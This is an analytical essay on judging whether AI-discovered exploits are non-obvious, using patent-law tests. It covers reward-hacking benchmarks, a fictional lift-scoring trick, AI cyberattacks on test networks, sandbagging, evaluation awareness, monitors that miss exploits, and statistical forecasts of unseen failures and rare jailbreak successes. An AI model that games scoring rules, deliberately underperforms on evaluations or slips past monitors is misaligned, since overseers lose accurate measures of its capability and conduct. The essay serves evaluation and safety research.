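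In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks" against well-defended targets. OpenAI gives examples of novelty, such as new ways for attackers to control the machines they have taken over, but its table of thresholds contains no method for deciding whether a strategy is novel. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, which would be a good occasion to add such a method.

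In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for "novel chemical/biological weapons production" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its note on the change, the company said that the new wording fits the threat better, but didn't explain how to tell a novel weapon from a known one. Google DeepMind avoided this problem in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework by basing its misuse thresholds on how much extra harm a model would make possible.

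OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "net new" before the company tracks it closely is the nearest thing to a patent office's fixed date. A risk is net new if nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools that predate frontier AI, and OpenAI suggests 2021 as the date. The requirement compares outcomes rather than methods, so if a gang that could once break into one hospital can now break into a thousand in the same way, the risk is net new even though the method is old.

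So far the missing definition has probably not changed a decision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 stayed below Critical because it could not attack well-defended targets from start to finish on its own. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. When OpenAI confirmed the rating, it cited Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days), which is enough for a Critical rating even without a novel strategy. The definition would matter for a model that could break into well-defended systems when given a broad goal, but only by familiar methods and without zero-days.

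### What the benchmarks detect

The easiest exploits to count are ones that the evaluators planted. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds loopholes to 21 text-based games. The model can look through files while it plays, and depending on the game, one may hold the answer, expose a bug in the game's code, or let the model read or add to its opponent's instructions. A program detects when the model uses any of these loopholes, so nobody has to read transcripts or argue about what counts. Twelve models cheated in 17.2% of trials on average. They used the code bugs most often (34.8%) and tampered with the opponent's instructions least often (3.8%).

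This design measures how readily a model takes a shortcut that the designers know about. It doesn't detect shortcuts they don't know about. Roth and colleagues also report how often each model wins without cheating, and that rate would be too high if a model won by an undetected shortcut, because the win would count as honest.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used more natural shortcuts, such as the grader's answers left in a folder that the model might come across. Exploit rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A program checks the log of each run against rules for six kinds of cheating. Thaman read 50 runs that the program had passed and found no cheating, but warns that the rules may miss new strategies from future models.

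Fifty clean runs are also compatible with a miss rate of nearly 6%. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts, the rate of detected exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, so it had started at about 6.5%. On this evidence, the program could be missing almost as many exploits as it catches.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built a test that detects strategies that aren't on its answer list. Each of its 72 simulated settings gives a model a set of rules and a score to maximise. For 32 settings, the researchers took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed its loopholes. They wrote another 20 with planted loopholes, then retold those in invented worlds to make the last 20. The model proposes a plan, and a second model works out the consequences and scores them. When a loophole succeeds, a patch closes it and the model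 has to find another. The model learns from its scores, without being told to look for loopholes.

The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes. Liu and colleagues also measured the novelty rate, the share of distinct strategies that matched nothing on the answer list. It was 12.8% for the historical rules, 34.2% for the planted loopholes and 32.6% for the invented worlds.

Showing that a loophole is not on the list is a much weaker finding than showing that it is non-obvious, partly because the novelty rate depends on the length of the list. If a model finds 100 distinct loopholes and the list contains 66 of them, the novelty rate is 34%. Adding another 20 of the model's loopholes to the list would lower the rate to 14%, although the model's output is the same. Regulators had spent years finding the historical loopholes, which may be why fewer strategies fell outside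 those lists.

A strategy can also be missing from the list but already public. The trained model sometimes found loopholes that reformers had already proposed closing but that no law had yet closed. Other strategies may not work. An AI judge gave the strategies in the invented worlds an average feasibility rating of 1.855 on a scale from 1 to 4.

The list also doesn't show what a skilled person would have found. The researchers gave an untrained copy of the model the same number of attempts, and it rediscovered 53.75% of the historical loopholes. This copy was in effect a reference model, and it could find most of what the trained model found. Some of its rediscoveries may be memory, because the historical loopholes were in the news long before the model's training ended.

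### Tests without an answer list

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test called Zero Energy. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test network imitates a large company's. Its builders worked through the likely threats, put the design through a security review, and left no intentional way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, by paths nobody had planted. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

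Parts of the patent test are already present here. Competent people had reviewed the network and missed these paths, which is a modest form of what patent law calls "failure of others", and GPT-5.6 Sol was the reference model under similar conditions. But the older model's failure doesn't show that any step in the attack was ingenious. If an attack takes 30 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 4% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 74%. Better reliability can therefore take models from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding without any new ideas.

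An evaluator could judge the attack one step at a time, as European examiners do, by starting the older model at different points along the newer model's route to find which step the older model can't complete. On Zero Energy, the evaluator would also have to account for a setup error that, according to Thesis9, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

OpenAI has begun to test its models for novelty in biology. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's description of EUREKA-Bench, in which a model invents methods for prediction tasks such as estimating a protein's stability. Graders score the method's novelty separately from its accuracy, which is sensible because a familiar method can work very well. The description doesn't specify what the method's novelty is measured against.

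The company also asked two experts in pandemic science to get ideas for biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This resembles the question in *KSR* of whether somebody would have combined things already known. But the experts used minimal prompts, to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. The Critical threshold concerns help for an expert, who could steer the model much better.

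### The lift that was always full

The following case shows how an evaluator might run the whole test. Nobody has run this benchmark, and its models, documents and numbers are fictional.

A benchmark asks models to write the control program for four lifts in a simulated office tower. The score is the average time between a passenger pressing the button and a lift opening its doors on that floor. One early model cheated by opening the doors and shutting them at once, so the organisers required doors to stay open for at least four seconds. A new model then scores far better than any before it. Its program keeps one lift full of passengers and sends it to answer calls. The doors open for four seconds, nobody can get in, and the call counts as answered. The people on the landing press the button again, which starts another short wait.

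The evaluators use June 1, the day of the winning run, as the cutoff date and save an archive of what was public by then. They also decide in advance to count a strategy as obvious if a skilled person would probably have found it in an ordinary review of the benchmark, which they equate with 20 tries by a reference model.

**The claim.** They include only what the trick needs:

1. A program controls lifts and earns a better score the sooner the doors open after a call.
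2. A lift with no room left stops at the call and holds its doors open for as long as the rules require.
3. The call counts as answered although nobody boards.
4. The program keeps a lift full for this purpose.

The number of lifts and the figure of four seconds stay out, since the trick would work with others.

Two people search the prior art for two days and find no source with all four elements, so the claim is new. The closest source is a report on call centres where staff met a target for fast answering by picking up the phone and putting the caller straight on hold. A lift handbook advises that full lifts should skip calls, because stopping wastes everybody's time. This looks like teaching away, but only weakly, since someone who only wants a high score has no reason to care about wasted time. The evaluators state the problem without mentioning full lifts: how to make calls count as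 answered sooner when the doors must stay open.

The reference model is the same company's model from the previous year. It gets the original task in ten wordings, and then the same task with an instruction to look for loopholes.

| | Original task | Told to look for loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model uses the full lift | 0 of 100 runs | 4 of 500 runs |
| New model uses the full lift | 31 of 100 runs | 58 of 100 runs |

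At a rate of 4 in 500, the reference model would have about a 15% chance of finding the trick in 20 tries. Even if these runs happened to understate its success rate, the chance is probably no more than about 30%.

Since the four-second rule came in, 26 teams have entered the benchmark. The organisers pay for reports of scoring faults, and the teams have reported nine, but not this one. Teams that entered before the rule don't count, because the simpler door trick still worked then and they had no reason to look further. This outside evidence is useful but not strong, since most of the teams were trying to build a good lift controller, not to cheat.

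Six judges, three lift engineers and three professional software testers, get the task and the code but not the result. They have an hour to list every way to get a high score, and only one of them, a tester, lists the full lift. Next they see eight strategies, three of which don't work, and five of the six correctly predict that the full lift will succeed. Finally, they receive the prior art and the reference model's success rate for each strategy, but still aren't told which one the new model used. They vote four to two that the full lift was not obvious. The two who disagree, both testers, think anybody familiar with the call-centre trick would have found it.

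The evaluators report that the strategy was new, that the judges voted narrowly that it was not obvious to them, and that last year's model did not produce it in 20 tries. They add that nearly everyone could see it would work once they had heard of it, so the difficulty was in thinking of it.

The verdict affects what the organisers do next. They could ban full lifts from answering calls, as they banned quick doors, but this model would probably come up with another trick they hadn't thought of. It would be better to score the time from a passenger's first press until that passenger arrives, which would make all tricks with the doors pointless. If the reference model had found the full-lift trick in a third of its runs, the organisers could have concluded that their review was careless and added one more rule.

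### Danger without novelty

The lift trick is clever but harmless, and many dangerous things are not clever. This is the main objection to using the test in safety work. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A patent examiner would have found nothing new in its method, which used an exploit that had been public for a month. Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw two months before the attack, which worked because so many people had not installed the update.

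Attackers use few new flaws, however. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jay Jacobs and colleagues found evidence of attacks using only about one in twenty of the flaws published between 2009 and 2018.

Results from the newest models strengthen the objection. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. An evaluator interested only in novelty would study the Firefox flaws and ignore the Linux exploits. But exploits for old flaws still work on machines that haven't been updated, and attackers may prefer a method already proved reliable.

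This argument against making novelty a condition of danger seems decisive. OpenAI accepts the point in its High level for biology, which covers help with known threats. Evaluators should therefore rate the danger first, based on what the model can do and how much harm would follow, and should never lower the rating because the method is familiar.

Obviousness is still worth asking about afterwards, because much of security consists of recognising things that have happened before. Virus scanners look for traces of known programs, and Thaman's benchmark looks for six known kinds of cheating. OpenAI calls novel cyberattacks the most serious kind because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Non-obviousness is a fair measure of unpredictability, since defenders are unlikely to have prepared for something that skilled people wouldn't have thought of. It doesn't measure scarcity, and novel attacks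 would no longer be scarce if a model could produce them on demand.

Some defences work whatever the method of attack. A hospital with backups that an attacker can't reach can recover however inventive the attack was. An alarm that reacts to large amounts of data leaving the network may catch a thief who got in by a new route. A verdict of non-obviousness therefore can't show that an attack would succeed. To find that out, the evaluator has to try it against the actual defences.

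If an attack succeeds, knowing whether it was obvious helps the defenders choose a remedy. If it was obvious, they neglected something known, and they can install the update or add the method to their list of known attacks. If it wasn't, adding it to the list protects against that attack and perhaps little else, so the money is better spent on backups and other defences that don't have to recognise the method.

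A company's case for releasing a model can also depend on whether the model's exploits are obvious. The company might argue that the model is safe because a monitor checks for every method in a catalogue of misuse. If an obvious exploit gets past the monitor, the catalogue had a gap, which staff can fill. But a non-obvious exploit that gets past it is evidence against the whole argument, even if it did no harm.

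### What it would cost

The lift case would take about 50 hours of skilled people's time and 800 runs. For a small simulation, the runs would probably cost less than the people. On Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, 800 runs would cost $40,000 or more. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in model usage, so giving a reference model the same budget 100 times would cost $10 million. For discoveries that expensive, evaluators would have to rely mostly on outside evidence.

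Few teams could run the full procedure on every odd transcript. They could search for prior art first, then try a few reference runs. The judges would see only the strategies that passed both steps, and only when their verdict would change a decision about safeguards or release.

### Secret verdicts

Unlike patent offices, evaluators of dangerous capabilities often can't publish what they examine. In the pandemic exercise that Turner describes, OpenAI released the experts' overall verdict but none of the findings, because the details could draw attention to harmful ideas. Even searching for prior art could leak those ideas, since the queries reveal what the searcher is interested in. Searching an offline archive would avoid this.

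Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the American government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if it could harm national security. The patent office still examines the application as usual, but it withholds the patent until the order ends. A few examiners and judges with security clearances could apply the inventive step test to a dangerous exploit in a similar way.

If the claim is too dangerous to publish, outsiders can't check its wording, which the verdict may depend on. An evaluator could still publish everything else, including the date, the length of the search, the number of runs and how the judges voted. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the claim. If the text became safe to release years later, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it.

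### Models that suspect a test

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz also worries that the models may have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in the biology tests. If so, the experts who found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at inventing biological threats may have underestimated its ability.

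Sandbagging would distort an obviousness test differently depending on which model did it. If the new model holds back, it never shows the strategy, and the evaluator has nothing to judge. If the older reference model holds back, the new model's strategy looks less obvious than it is. OpenAI's framework recommends testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a high estimate of what the model could do without it. A high estimate is cautious for the new model but not for the reference model, because overestimating what the reference model could do makes the new model's strategy look more obvious than it is.

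An evaluator can check the reference model by giving it a control task, in the same setting and with the same prompts, that requires a different exploit the model has readily used before. If the model fails this task too, either it is holding back or something is wrong with the setup, and its failure to find the new strategy is very weak evidence that it couldn't have found it.

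## Can the test help forecast unexpected exploits?

An exploit that somebody has predicted in detail is no longer unexpected when it happens. If any skilled person could have made the prediction, the exploit was also obvious. Forecasting unexpected exploits therefore sounds impossible. But a fire insurer doesn't know which houses will burn next year, and can still forecast the number of fires well enough to set its prices. People who test AI models can make three kinds of forecast, which the hide-and-seek experiment illustrates:

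1. A particular exploit: a seeker will ride a box to the hiders' shelter.
2. A class of exploits: agents will find some way to abuse the physics engine.
3. A rate: one in 50 of the tricks that the agents find will be of a new kind that skilled people would not have thought of.

The paradox applies only to forecasts of particular exploits. Researchers knew that agents often abuse physics engines, so they could have forecast this class of exploit without anticipating box surfing. A forecast of how often exploits occur doesn't specify any of them, so it can be right even if every exploit is a surprise.

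A developer who expects a particular exploit can close the loophole in advance. One who expects only a class of exploits can still watch for them or change the scoring. An estimate of the rate of unexpected exploits helps a developer decide how long to keep testing and how much to spend on defences that work against methods nobody has seen, such as backups.

### Lists of what people would try

Evaluators could turn the legal idea of "obvious to try" into a forecast by asking skilled people, before the model runs, to list every exploit they would attempt. Such lists already help against hindsight bias, and evaluators could also score their accuracy. Nobody appears to have published such a score for a model's exploits, so the following numbers are invented.

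Ten engineers look at a benchmark in which a model must make a web page load faster. They write 100 entries in total, describing 40 different exploits. The model then exploits a flaw in 200 of its runs, and judges sort these exploits into 30 kinds.

| | Kinds of exploit | Finds |
|---|---|---|
| On the engineers' list | 15 | 170 |
| Not on the list | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 200 |

The engineers predicted 85% of the exploits found, but only half of the different kinds. If the organisers added a check for every entry on the engineers' list, they would catch most of the cheating in an ordinary run, but someone determined to cheat would still have 15 kinds of exploit to choose from.

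The score also has to penalise long lists of vague entries. The engineers could give each entry one probability that the model will try it and another that it will work if tried. These match the American requirements of a reason to try and a reasonable expectation of success. Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). An engineer who gives an 80% probability that the model will try an exploit gets a penalty of 0.04 if the model tries it and 0.64 if it doesn't.

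An exploit missing from the list may still be obvious, because ten engineers with limited time will forget some. The overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many they forgot. Suppose 20 of the 40 exploits each came from only one engineer. Those make up 20 of the 100 entries, so about a fifth of an eleventh engineer's ideas would probably be new to the list. The organisers should then ask more engineers before calling the missing exploits non-obvious.

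### Counting what turned up only once

That last step used the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Biologists use it to work out how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't yet seen:

chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ kinds found exactly once / all finds

Suppose that 12 of the model's 30 kinds of exploit turned up only once in its 200 finds. The chance that the next find is of a new kind is then about 12/200, or 6%. This is because a find's kind is missing from the other 199 finds only if it turned up once, which is true of 12 of the 200 finds. The next find is in almost the same position, except that it will be compared with 200 finds instead of 199.

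A new kind of exploit may still be obvious, so the third type of forecast also requires judges to assess obviousness. If they decide that 3 of the 12 were not obvious, the chance that the next find is both new and non-obvious is about 3/200, or 1.5%. With only three cases, the true chance could easily be half or double that.

Even the 6% is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the estimate to model errors, quotes a guarantee that holds for any mix of kinds. With N finds, the estimate is at least 95% likely to be within this distance of the truth:

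1/N + 2.42 · √(ln 80 / N)

The worst-case error is 36 percentage points for 200 finds, which is too large to be useful, and 3.6 points for 20,000. The usual error with 200 finds would be a few points, so an evaluator shouldn't treat 6% and 8% as different results.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to software testing. Testers often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to expose flaws. *STADS* treats each input as an animal and the behaviour it triggers, such as a path through the code, as its species. Testers who have found no flaws can then report an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. The follow-up, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), explains that the estimate provides this limit because a flaw would itself be a new species.

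Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs.

Even if each input has a low chance of exposing a flaw, the flaw can turn up often when there are many inputs. Böhme imagines a client who wants the chance of finding a vulnerability to be below one in 100 million. At the time, Google's fuzzing service generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects, or up to about 200 billion per project. At that rate, a flaw exposed by one input in 100 million would turn up about 2,000 times a day. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot with a billion users.

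### New failures in coding agents

Researchers have recently begun applying the estimate to AI systems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to cover situations that a system has met too rarely to handle reliably, as well as those it has never met. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply it to a developer's decision about when to stop testing.

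A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops testing as soon as it looks low will often stop on a lucky day. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer looks. They explain it as a game in which a gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure has dropped below, say, 10%. The gambler gains a little money from each session without a new kind of failure and loses some when one appears. If the money grows 20-fold, the developer can stop testing, with at most a 5% risk of stopping too early.

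The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions of people using coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the failures, and software grouped them into 538 categories. The chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure started at about 15% and slowly fell below 10%. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10%.

Every failure is new at first, so the initial 15% is the rate at which sessions fail. Even when the chance of a new kind of failure has dropped to 10%, two thirds of failures are still of a kind nobody has seen. Li and colleagues drew their samples repeatedly from the same sessions so that they would know the right answer. Their experiment therefore shows that the statistics work, but not that future users will resemble past ones.

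### Forecasting a rare behaviour

Evaluators who can name the behaviour they fear can use a different method. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the problem that a developer may test a model on a few hundred prompts before users send it billions. If 100 attempts to get dangerous instructions all fail, the count of successes is zero, even though some of those prompts may have come much closer to succeeding than others.

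Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's chance of producing the dangerous answer, even if it is one in a million. They then calculate how much the best prompt should improve as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the success rate of the best prompt in about n, the relationship is:

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

The constants C and k are fitted to the ten most successful prompts in the test. Suppose that the best prompt in 100 works once in 10^6 tries and the best in 1,000 works once in 10^4. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. It should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 with 10,000 prompts and about 1.8 with 100,000, so the best prompt in 100,000 would work about once in 60 tries.

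When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. In a broader set of tests on the best prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. That margin is wide, but narrow enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk.

An evaluator could use this method to estimate whether a reference model would produce a certain exploit if given more tries than the evaluator can run. Most of the experiments, however, tested for a set answer or keyword, whose probability a computer can calculate without running the model thousands of times. This is harder for an exploit, because it may take hundreds of steps and the model can word each step in many ways. The method also can't reveal a behaviour nobody has thought to look for, so it can forecast a specified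 class of exploits but not how often unexpected ones will occur.

### When the estimates fail

Both methods assume that future attempts will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt, but real attackers share what works and build on it. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between testers and users, but only if they know how large it is.

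The way evaluators search also affects the estimate. Böhme's fuzzer built new inputs from promising old ones, which breaks the assumption, though the resulting error shrank as testing went on. Patching can cause a larger error. If the organisers close each loophole as soon as the model uses it, every kind of exploit appears exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate is 100% however few loopholes remain.

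The estimate also depends on how judges group the exploits. If they put all 200 under "cheating", no kind turned up only once and the estimate is zero. If they treat every difference in the code as a new kind, the estimate is 100%. Li and colleagues had roughly 750 failures in 538 categories, or about 1.4 per category, and broader categories would have given a lower estimate. Broad and narrow patent claims raise the same problem. For safety work, the best rule is probably Li and colleagues' suggestion to count a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it.

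The estimate also doesn't measure harm. It could give a 1% chance of a new exploit whether that exploit is a way to cheat at a game or a way to shut down a hospital. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected damage if an event too rare to show up in testing could cause unlimited harm.

Figures from earlier tests can be useless for forecasting what a stronger model will do. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, describes Zero Energy as the most difficult network of its kind that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break in, so an evaluator had no successful attacks to count and no warning that both Astra models would succeed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber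 capability demands a response* (2026).

Studies of how much AI helps people hack have become outdated just as quickly. A RAND study of 2025 language models found that they gave no statistically significant help, and that users almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reports that the agents of April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

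### How well have forecasters done?

If old test results don't carry over to a new model, forecasters have to estimate how much stronger the new model will be. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8, and the second by a factor of 5.9. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

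Several groups have compared forecasts with results:

- Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel from April and May 2026.
- Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, grades many forecasts, including Todd's own from August 2025.
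- Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a laboratory trial.

The forecasts in the table are medians, except for Todd's.

| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Cybench (hacking-competition tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
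| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Novices with AI help who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Parry and colleagues |

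Security was the weakest of the five benchmark forecasts in Epoch AI's review. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons to High in 2025, but OpenAI did so. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly novel threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but a model could also reach High by helping people who have basic training make a threat of any kind, so these forecasters had paid too much attention to novelty.

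Most of the underestimates seem to come from the general pace of progress, not from single surprises. Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024 and it was unclear in early 2025 whether this would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old and new trends, and the new one continued. Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception. When the institute's survey opened, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. This one model doubled that figure before the survey closed. AISI couldn't tell whether the jump in its own hacking tests was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

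Mathematics was a bigger surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights. He misjudged what models could do as well as how soon, which is a reason to doubt that non-obvious exploits will remain rare.

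Forecasters have also overestimated what AI would do. In the laboratory trial, slightly fewer novices succeeded with AI (5.2%) than without it (6.6%), a difference that may well be due to chance. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of the group with AI would succeed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

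Evaluators therefore can't correct for the pace by raising every forecast. Exploits of software and scoring rules are probably more like the benchmarks that people underestimated than the laboratory trial, because a model can test them on a computer and get the result immediately. But none of these surveys included a question about how many non-obvious exploits a model would find, so nobody knows how well people forecast that number.

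Experts can also disagree widely about security risks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites two panels of human experts whose estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel of language models came within 5 points of one of the human panels, and its estimates closely tracked real benchmark results. Models could therefore forecast the next model's capabilities inexpensively, but their agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy if those experts expect progress to come later than it does.

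A developer could also use its past releases to correct its forecasts. Suppose the Good–Turing estimate from the old model's exploits was 6% at each of three releases, but 15%, then 18%, then 24% of the new model's exploits were of a new kind. The forecast for the next release should then start at about 20% or higher, even if the estimate is again 6%. If judges had sorted the new kinds into obvious and non-obvious each time, the developer could correct its forecast of non-obvious exploits in the same way.
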